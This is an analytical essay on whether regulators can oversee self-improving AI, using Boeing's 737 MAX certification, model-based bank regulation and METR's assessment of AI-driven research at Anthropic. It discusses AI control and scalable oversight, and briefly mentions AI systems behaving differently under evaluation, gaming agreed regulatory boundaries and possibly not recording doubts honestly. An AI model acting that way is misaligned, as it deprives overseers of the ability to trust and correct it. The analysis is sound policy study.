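# Can institutions oversee AI that improves itself faster than they can regulate it?

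## The problem of overseeing AI that improves itself

Overseeing artificial intelligence means checking AI systems and correcting them when they go wrong. Some overseers are public bodies, such as regulators and legislative committees. Others are independent evaluators (outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims), staff inside the companies, or even other AI systems. Public bodies can act only as fast as hearings, audits and statutes allow. Meanwhile, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have begun to delegate the work of building new models to their existing ones.

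AI that improves itself creates two difficulties for overseers. Development may move faster than they can respond. The systems may also become more capable than anyone who checks them, and then extra time would not help much. This difference in capability between a system and its overseer is the capability gap. Institutions' ability to keep meaningful control while still serving the public depends on both the speed of development and the size of this gap.

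### Machines that design machines

The idea of AI that builds better AI predates the technology. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, outlined it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He suggested that once engineers had a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, they could educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow and guessed that the date would be 1978. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations.

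Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its standard form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. In a passage that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints in full, Good adds that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings sometimes omit this condition, as Gizmodo does by ending the quotation just before it. For oversight, the condition is the most important part of the passage, because an overseer who takes advice on control from the system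 being controlled needs an independent way to tell good advice from bad.

Good's premises show how a loop could start, but not how fast it would run or how far it would go. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and new designs need computing power and experiments as well as ideas. Good acknowledged in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a limit, though he thought this unlikely.

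Recursive self-improvement is the current term for a loop in which an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system then makes further improvements. *When AI builds itself*, by the frontier developer Anthropic, applies the term to a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." The current stage is AI research automation, in which AI systems do part of the research and engineering behind new AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A company might use a model only to suggest hypotheses, or it might give the whole sequence to teams of AI systems.

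People often use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that only speeds up AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic reported early signs of such a speed-up, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it recursive self-improvement. In the same article Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. His forecast is about that closed loop, which partial automation may or may not lead to.

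In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that AI will reach recursive self-improvement soon. Salvaggio accepts that models have become much better at writing code, but attributes the gains to training on tasks whose answers a computer can mark right or wrong. A computer can't mark the choice of a research question in the same way. In one experiment from the summer of 2026, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished human papers. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. A single experiment on mid-2026 models is weak evidence of a lasting limit, and METR, an independent evaluator, attributes most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI help with code. Oversight can also come under strain well before AI can improve itself without people, because faster engineering gives overseers more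 to check in less time, even if people still choose every research question.

### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

Regulators have faced fast-moving technologies before. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of their predicament in 1980. He argued that when a technology is at an early stage, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and that by the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

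Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the harm, other technologies depended on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason why control is difficult: groups with an interest in keeping a technology grow up around it and obstruct attempts to control it.

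Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and undone cheaply. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that a developer who cannot foresee the harms cannot know how much to spend on it. Croy holds that foresight comes in degrees, and that most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. AI seems to be one of them. Writers have discussed losing control of it since Good, and much of the disagreement is about likelihood and timing. But the remedy also requires time for society to learn from experience before the technology becomes hard to change. Society had decades to do this with the car. If AI research speeds itself up, there will be less time, and a developer that has come to rely on AI for its own research will have a strong reason to resist going back to working without it.

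The pacing problem is the narrower complaint that technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. Andrew Askland, introducing Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), gives privacy as an example. Rules on information technology often fail because they are based on practices that have already changed, and they may not cover new practices. Some of the law's slowness has a purpose, since people can plan around a law only if it stays the same for a while.

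A regulator can sometimes ease the problem without working faster. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices specify in advance how a device may change after approval, so the agency doesn't have to review every update. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six governance arrangements and considers this the most transferable idea among them, but cautions that a system able to game the agreed boundaries would defeat it.

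### Knowing less than the firm

Regulators nearly always know less than the firms they regulate. Economists explain why this matters with the principal-agent problem, which can arise whenever one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) whose actions may not serve the principal's interests. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) describes three ways the principal can lack information. For example, someone who hires a builder cannot watch every hour of the work (hidden action), cannot tell beforehand how skilled the builder is (hidden information), and may be unable to prove bad work to a court even after seeing it (non-verifiability).

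A public authority faces the same problem with a monopoly whose costs it does not know. If it pays too little, the firm will not produce, and if it pays too much, taxpayers fund needless profits. The Nobel Prize's *Market power and regulation* (2014) describes a way around this that Jean Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont found in 1986. The authority offers a menu of contracts. One reimburses a large share of the firm's costs, while another reimburses less but pays a higher price for the service. Out of self-interest, a firm whose costs are high and hard to cut picks the first, and a firm that can cut its costs picks the second. The authority gets a tolerable result without knowing the costs in advance.

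Tirole also analysed how a regulator and a firm may collude to hide information from the government, which depends on the regulator for information about the industry. The regulator can end up acting as the firm's advocate. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts toward serving the industry it regulates.

All of this assumes that somebody outside the firm could understand its business if the firm opened its books. Rost argues that this assumption fails when the capability gap is large. Even if a developer handed over a model's parameters and all its training records, the recipients might still be unable to work out what the model will do. When people lack expertise, they usually check whether rival experts agree, whose past judgements held up, and who has money at stake. These checks require other experts of comparable standing, and a model that outperforms every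 available expert has no human peers. Much of its track record also comes from evaluations, and it may behave differently when it recognises that it is being evaluated.

Rost's evidence that governance weakens as the gap grows is modest. He was the only person who rated the six arrangements, and the most capable models fell under some of the newest and weakest of them, so the ratings cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of poor design, as Rost acknowledges. Some means of control also remain despite a capability gap. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and a computer can verify a formal proof that no person could have written. A regulator can also order a shutdown without understanding a system's internal workings, although knowing when to order one is harder.

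Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer can reliably supervise a stronger AI system. It is needed because developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Proposals include debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, and weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model helps train a stronger one. In nested oversight, a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which can check an even stronger one once it is trusted too. These methods could improve an overseer's judgement, but they don't give the overseer access to a company's models or the authority to halt a training run.

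### The oversight gap

How much this matters in practice depends on how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. Chan and colleagues call these oversight demand and oversight achieved, and define the oversight gap as the first minus the second. By oversight, they mean the extent to which an actor understands the AI research process and exercises informed control over it. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply this, which includes expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. A company may achieve less oversight than its capacity allows because it wants to save money or is careless.

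Suppose researchers make 100 changes a week to a company's training code, and every change needs a check. Reviewers have time to check 90 but check only 80, which leaves a gap of 20 changes that need a check and don't get one. AI agents then raise the output to 300 changes a week, and AI review tools raise review capacity to 280. If the agents are reliable enough that only 200 changes need a check, and reviewers check 190, the gap falls to 10. If all 300 need a check and the company rushes and checks only 150, the gap grows to 150, even though review capacity has roughly tripled. Real oversight is harder to count, because one decision to train a new model may matter more than a thousand routine changes.

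Chan and colleagues describe several ways automation could narrow the gap. It could free researchers from routine coding and leave them more time for review. AI agents produce extensive logs of their work, and a company can monitor the agents more continuously than human staff would accept. More capable systems may also make fewer errors.

The same automation could widen the gap. Agents produce more work per hour for people to review, and some of their results may be hard to follow. Researchers who no longer write the code lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it. A company may also employ fewer researchers, so fewer people would make decisions about dangerous capabilities. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential.

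There is little data on which effects will be stronger. Chan and colleagues propose measurements that companies could start taking, including the share of AI-produced work found to be defective at each level of review. Demand for oversight is hard to quantify because people disagree about how much delay to accept for more safety. They therefore track changes in demand and leave its absolute level open. Someone still has to decide how much oversight is enough, which is partly a political choice.

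### What an overseer needs

The question of whether institutions can oversee self-improving AI is easier to handle when split into four: whether an overseer can see what is happening, judge it, act in time, and answer to the public.

How much regulators can see depends on what they have access to. Drug companies have to let inspectors into their factories, and tax authorities can demand a firm's financial records. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that such rights depend on first deciding what firms must do, which governments have yet to do for much of modern AI.

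Overseers can do little with access if they lack the competence to judge what they see. French law requires judges to decide whether a company's layoffs are justified. Tirole, in remarks that the Becker Friedman Institute reports, said that the judges "have no clue", even though they had the case in front of them and the power to rule on it.

The pacing problem most directly threatens an institution's ability to act in time. A food inspector who finds contaminated meat has to stop it before shops sell it. The same finding a month later may help a court assign blame, but it comes too late to protect the customers who ate the meat.

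An overseer must also answer to the people it acts for. Residents of a town can read its restaurant inspection results, demand an explanation when inspectors pass a dirty kitchen, and vote out the council that employs the inspectors. These powers match the three conditions of accountability that Rost takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens: others can observe the conduct, require a justification, and impose consequences.

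People use the word "alignment" both for making an AI system behave and for making an institution answer to the public. An AI system is aligned with human values when it acts as people intend and in keeping with what they care about, and an institution is aligned with them when its decisions serve the people it exists to serve. The first does not guarantee the second, since a model can follow its developer's instructions perfectly while the developer uses it against the public interest. Good touched on both problems. His 1962 wish for United Nations control concerned who should be in charge of the system, and his docile machine of 1965 concerned the system itself.

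LaCroix therefore asks for whom any aligned system is aligned. In predictive policing, where software trained on past arrests helps to direct patrols, the communities that the police watch most closely have the least opportunity to correct the model. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance and cannot be left to engineering alone. But governance also needs engineering, because even a regulator that acts only in the public interest cannot put its values into effect through a system whose behaviour it cannot check.

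## Aviation and banking regulators who relied on the firms they regulated

Regulators who lack expertise often rely on the firms they oversee to supply it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner, and it authorises the manufacturers' own employees to do much of the checking. Banking regulators let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their loans are, and the result determines how much capital the banks need. There were sensible reasons for both arrangements, but in each case the firm assessing the risk could save money by finding less of it.

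### How Boeing employees came to certify Boeing aircraft

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) traces delegation to the 1920s, when federal agencies relied on private individuals to help inspect and test aircraft. The FAA has used manufacturers' employees since its creation in 1958. In 2005 it set up the present system, in which a company such as Boeing receives the authority as an organisation and runs a unit of employees who act on the FAA's behalf. These employees decide whether a design meets FAA requirements, while the company pays and supervises them.

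The main argument for delegation is that a company's engineers know its products better than officials can. Delegation is also cheap. Elias reports that the FAA's certification service has about 1,350 staff and a budget of about $260 million a year, and oversees about 1,600 manufacturers. If company engineers handle the routine checks, FAA engineers can concentrate on designs that are new or critical to safety. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to make full use of its power to delegate, to speed up certification.

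Delegation's defenders can also point to aviation's safety record. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes an FAA figure that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. So flying can be very safe while company employees do most of the certification work. It is hard to tell how much delegation contributed, since safety also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. The figure for 2010 to 2018 also covers only US airlines, so it leaves out the 189 people who died on an Indonesian airliner in 2018, in the first of two crashes of the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

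In 2013 the FAA delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, or 32 percent. A certification plan sets out how the company will show that part of a design meets the rules. By November 2016, four months before final approval, Boeing had 79 of 91 plans, or 87 percent. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives. In February 2017 unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors objected to a plan to move effort from checking designs before approval to auditing them afterwards. They argued that a late audit was unlikely to find an unsafe feature, and that passengers would be flying with it in the meantime.

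### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The 737 MAX updated a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than its predecessor's and sat in a different place, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

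Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a small change. It had agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required pilots to train for the new model in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. They warned in their notes that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's authorised representatives approved the plan, and the House committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA about it.

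Boeing also withheld a test result from the FAA. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the condition "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test but did not report it to the FAA, and no rule required them to.

In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. A few hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request knew either. Boeing did not go back and analyse what would happen if the redesigned system failed.

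Boeing denies that it hid MCAS, pointing out that its employees told the FAA about the system many times and sometimes called it new. The committee accepts that they did. But an expert panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes found that the information had gone in pieces to disconnected groups, so hardly anyone could understand the system as a whole. The certification process produced 88 papers on particular features of the aircraft, and none was specifically about MCAS.

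The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but gave it up for both in the last months before certification. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of one analysis because some information needed correcting, and at the same time gave Boeing the authority to approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft that March.

The panel believed that FAA engineers would probably have spotted the danger of MCAS if they had known its details. MCAS moved the stabiliser, a large surface on the tail that could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose. The panel doubted that the FAA's Boeing office had enough experienced engineers, but on this account the FAA's main problem was that it lacked a full description of the system.

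### Two crashes and a reform

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered the flight-control software MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. Nine days later the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive that did not mention MCAS, and the aircraft kept flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March. The FAA had the legal power to ground it throughout, but did not use that power until four and a half months after the first crash.

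The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed design errors and secrecy at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture. The committee had evidence of this capture. FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, once over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and once over lightning protection on the 787. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of the authorised representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure. In a later survey of FAA staff, 56 percent of those in the certification service thought the agency was under too much outside influence and that this was affecting safety.

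Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general supported the report's central finding by concluding that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The audit also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. This reflects worse on the process than a breach of the rules would have, because better enforcement would not have fixed the problem. It also complicates the charge that Boeing had captured the FAA, since some of the agency's closeness to Boeing came from a policy of delegation that Congress had encouraged for years.

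Congress changed course in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each of a company's authorised representatives itself and appoint safety advisers who stay in contact with them, according to the committee summary in AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. According to Elias, the Act also made it unlawful for a company to put undue pressure on these representatives or give them work unrelated to certification. It barred the FAA from rewarding its own staff for meeting certification deadlines, repealed the 2018 instructions to speed up certification, and authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers and other specialists.

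The FAA still delegates to representatives who work for the manufacturer. Two months after the Act, the inspector general judged that the structure at Boeing did not make these representatives independent enough, and was unsure whether the FAA could detect the next serious hazard there. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the audit's recommendations. The inspector general's office lists two as open, including one to update the rule on how the FAA reviews new technology in an old design. MCAS entered service as new technology of this kind.

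### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything, so regulators require a minimum. They set it as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. A loan of 100 with a risk weight of 50 percent counts as 50, so at a requirement of 8 percent the bank needs 4 of capital for it.

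The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors from the main economies agree on common standards, originally gave all ordinary company loans the same risk weight. A bank therefore needed as much capital for a loan to a solid company as for a loan to a shaky one that paid more interest, which made the riskier loan more attractive. Basel II, the 2004 revision, was meant to correct this. It let banks with approved models estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. Other banks stayed on a standard method with weights that the regulators set. The case for using banks' models resembled the case for delegation in aviation, since banks generally know their borrowers much better than supervisors do.

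The weakness of letting banks estimate their own risk is that a lower estimate lets them hold less capital. A bank gave up very little by reporting a low risk, so its report was less informative than a firm's choice under the contracts that Tirole and Laffont designed for monopolies. Under those contracts, a firm gives something up whichever option it picks, so its choice reveals something true about its costs.

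In *The limits of model-based regulation*, first circulated in 2014, the economists Behn, Haselmann and Vig used German data on individual loans to test what banks did with this freedom. German banks moved their lending to the new approach in stages, so the economists could compare loans under the models with loans still under the standard method.

The banks' estimates of default rates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If a model predicted that 10 of 1,000 borrowers would default, an error of this size would mean that 15 to 20 did. Loans that banks made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the standard method, yet they carried significantly lower risk weights. Banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests that the people who priced them knew about the risk that the regulatory model left out.

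Honest mistakes could explain part of the gap, since most forecasts look too optimistic in a bad economy. But the final version, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), reports that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it, which honest mistakes explain less well. Large banks also benefited at the expense of smaller ones. The study covers one country, and banks elsewhere may have behaved differently.

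Closer examination of the models by supervisors might not help, because these models had already passed a supervisor's review, and a bank that expects officials to use its findings against it has a reason to find out less. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists argued that simpler, more transparent rules would do more for financial stability than further complexity.

### A floor under the model's result

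In 2017 the Basel Committee added a simple rule of this kind on top of the models. It is called the output floor. A bank works out its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own model and once with the standard method, and may not go below 72.5 percent of the standard figure. As a formula, the figure that counts is

max(model result, 0.725 × standard result).

If a bank's model calculates risk-weighted assets of 40 where the standard method gives 100, the bank would need 8 percent of 40, or 3.2, in capital without the floor. The floor raises risk-weighted assets to 72.5 and the capital requirement to 5.8. If the bank adjusts its model to produce 30, the requirement is still 5.8, so the bank gains nothing. If the model produces 90, the floor has no effect and the bank needs 7.2.

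This works even if the regulator does not understand the model, because officials check that the bank has put its loans into the right standard categories and multiplied correctly. The same idea could have helped with MCAS if someone had thought of a suitable rule beforehand. If a rule had barred any automatic system from moving the tail based on one sensor's reading, an inspector could have enforced it by counting sensors, without understanding the software. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors.

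A floor limits how much a bank can gain by understating its risk, but it does not make the bank's estimate more accurate. A bank can still go up to 27.5 percent below the standard figure. The rule is also unfair to a bank whose loans are safer than the floor assumes, since it has to hold the same capital as one that cheated. Once the floor applies, a bank can replace a safe loan with a riskier one from the same standard category without changing its requirement, which is the old problem the models were supposed to solve. The floor also depends on the standard weights, so if they are too low for some kind of loan, the floor is too low as well.

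Nine years after the agreement, the floor is only partly in force. The EU's floor started at 50 percent in 2025, rose to 55 percent in 2026, and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030, so even a rule this simple will take at least 13 years to come fully into force there. The UK plans to start in January 2027. US regulators proposed a 72.5 percent floor in 2023 but went back to redraft the plan after banks strongly opposed it. Since 2010, however, US law has required large banks to meet the minimum under the standard method as well as under their own models. This amounts to a floor of 100 percent, though the American standard method differs from the Basel one.

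### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers are in a similar position to Boeing and the German banks. They know more about their models than any official does and run many of the safety tests themselves. A worrying result can delay a product. Whoever decides that a change is minor has a good deal of power. Boeing called MCAS an addition to speed trim, and a developer could call a much more capable model an update. Safety staff at AI developers could face the same pressure as Boeing's representatives, since their employer also sells the model. Regulatory capture is as much a danger in AI policy as it was at the FAA.

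The MAX case is less useful as a guide to a large capability gap. MCAS was fairly simple software, and competent engineers with the full file could have seen what was wrong with it. Rost worries that full access may not be enough, which is a harder problem than the FAA had. Reforms like those of 2020, such as more specialists and less pressure on company staff, help an overseer who could understand the system if given the chance.

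Aircraft and loans also do not redesign themselves. Boeing's engineers changed MCAS in 2016, and within hours an FAA official was making a decision on outdated information. That was one redesign in a programme that took years. If AI systems do much of the research behind their successors, changes of that importance could come far more often. Some of the people who made the changes at Boeing also worried about them. One authorised representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and another raised concerns after a test flight in 2016. Their colleagues did not act on these warnings, but investigators could later find them in emails. It is uncertain whether AI agents in the same role would raise such doubts, or record them honestly.

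Regulators also learn about banks and aircraft in ways that may not carry over to AI. Banks make so many loans that researchers can compare predicted defaults with actual ones. The same method would work for an AI system's everyday errors, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. Aviation regulators learned from a crash, but the FAA did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX until after a second one.

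The output floor looks like the most promising rule to copy because it requires so little understanding of the system it limits. But it needs a second measure of risk that the firm cannot manipulate, and AI has no agreed equivalent of the standard method. Computing power is one candidate. An inspector can measure it without knowing how a model works, which is part of the appeal of capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. However, better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing power, and a self-improving system would be finding better algorithms. Company loans in 2026 are much like those in 2017, so the 72.5 percent floor still means roughly what it did, but a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable systems every year. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would need to judge how capable the systems had become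 to know how far to lower it.

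## METR's outside measurement of AI-driven research at Anthropic

The best evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research is in the developers' own records, which outsiders rarely see. In August 2026 Anthropic opened some of its records to METR, an independent nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California. METR wanted to know whether the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication.

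### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in as much time as two and a half full-time employees would and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. They also studied internal data on headcount, the use of AI, the computing power used for training, and scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, including some scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

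METR worked only from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse any request for data (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so before METR had reached a conclusion, so outsiders still don't know whether safety research is getting a steady share.

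METR is funded by donations and took no money from Anthropic, whereas Boeing paid the employees who certified its aircraft. METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR still needs the goodwill of the companies it studies, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised their redactions.

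### A capability score that rises faster

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark stops being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly, but a combined score can keep rising while some of the tests remain hard. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It dated each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it.

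Benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR illustrates this by saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models analysts include and how they assume the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. The second choice matters because the index has no natural unit, and nobody knows whether ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down. METR's alternative analyses, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates ranging from 1.1, which would mean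 hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. It offered two possible explanations for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated what those models could do, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores less reliable than Anthropic's.

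Most of METR's team settled on a figure of about two, taking into account other evidence that Anthropic did not let them publish. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that a computer can grade. Much valuable work, such as choosing what to research next, is messier. METR's findings therefore do not refute Salvaggio's objection that models improve most on tasks a computer can mark, since those are the tasks METR measured. The index also does not measure whether a model behaves safely.

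### One jump or a lasting change

Sceptics had a reasonable case while they could see only Anthropic's released models. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models fit a less dramatic account, in which Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, was a single large step and progress otherwise continued at its old rate.

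The main reply is that the unreleased models kept to the steeper trend after Mythos, which made a lasting change look more plausible to METR than a single jump. Mowshowitz adds that the estimates have risen as newer models came in. In its documents, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 or more about six weeks before his article and later at about 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

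Public indicators are a poor substitute for such data. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd shows that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Total growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which had been growing about 10-fold a year throughout, became a larger share of the total.

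Other doubts remain after the reply. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes any later gain look larger. Its models are also beginning to reach the maximum score on many benchmarks, which makes recent progress harder to measure. The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is good, but the public evidence for a doubling is much weaker.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

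METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2, for example, it would be about 1.2 without AI's help. METR called the judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the answer.

METR confidently ruled out the most obvious rival explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued in 2025 that competition between companies was likely the strongest force behind that year's progress. Competition may make a company hire more people and adopt AI tools sooner, so these causes are hard to separate.

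In an interview, a researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they try far more now that AI writes the code. AI is automating part of the research here, but people are still in charge. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

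Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same work, adds that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from below 10 percent before February 2025. In records of real research, Claude's suggestion for the next step beat the human choice 64 percent of the time.

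*AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that two leading labs disclosed in September 2026 how far AI was taking over the development of its successors. Anthropic estimated that month that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which have a stake in the result. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data and estimates that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027.

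These figures measure how much work AI does, which may be very different from how much it helps. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that AI may use more lines of code than a person for the same job, and that people are tempted to write programs they hardly need when code is so easy to produce. Staff impressions of their own speed are unreliable too. In an earlier METR trial, software developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. Those developers had little experience with AI tools, which is no longer true of Anthropic's engineers, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust such impressions.

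### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential details that competitors could use to speed up their own work. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

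METR could publish the benchmark analysis, its overall conclusions about risk, and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic withheld estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, forecasts, and details of what might slow the company down. For example, METR reported finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but readers cannot see the analysis of bottlenecks.

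Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the withheld details had commercial value and might help rival developers accelerate. The second reason has some merit for safety, because publishing methods for faster AI research would make the pacing problem worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

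The loss is greater because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they have to rely on METR's judgement. METR itself thought the public had to rely on that judgement too much.

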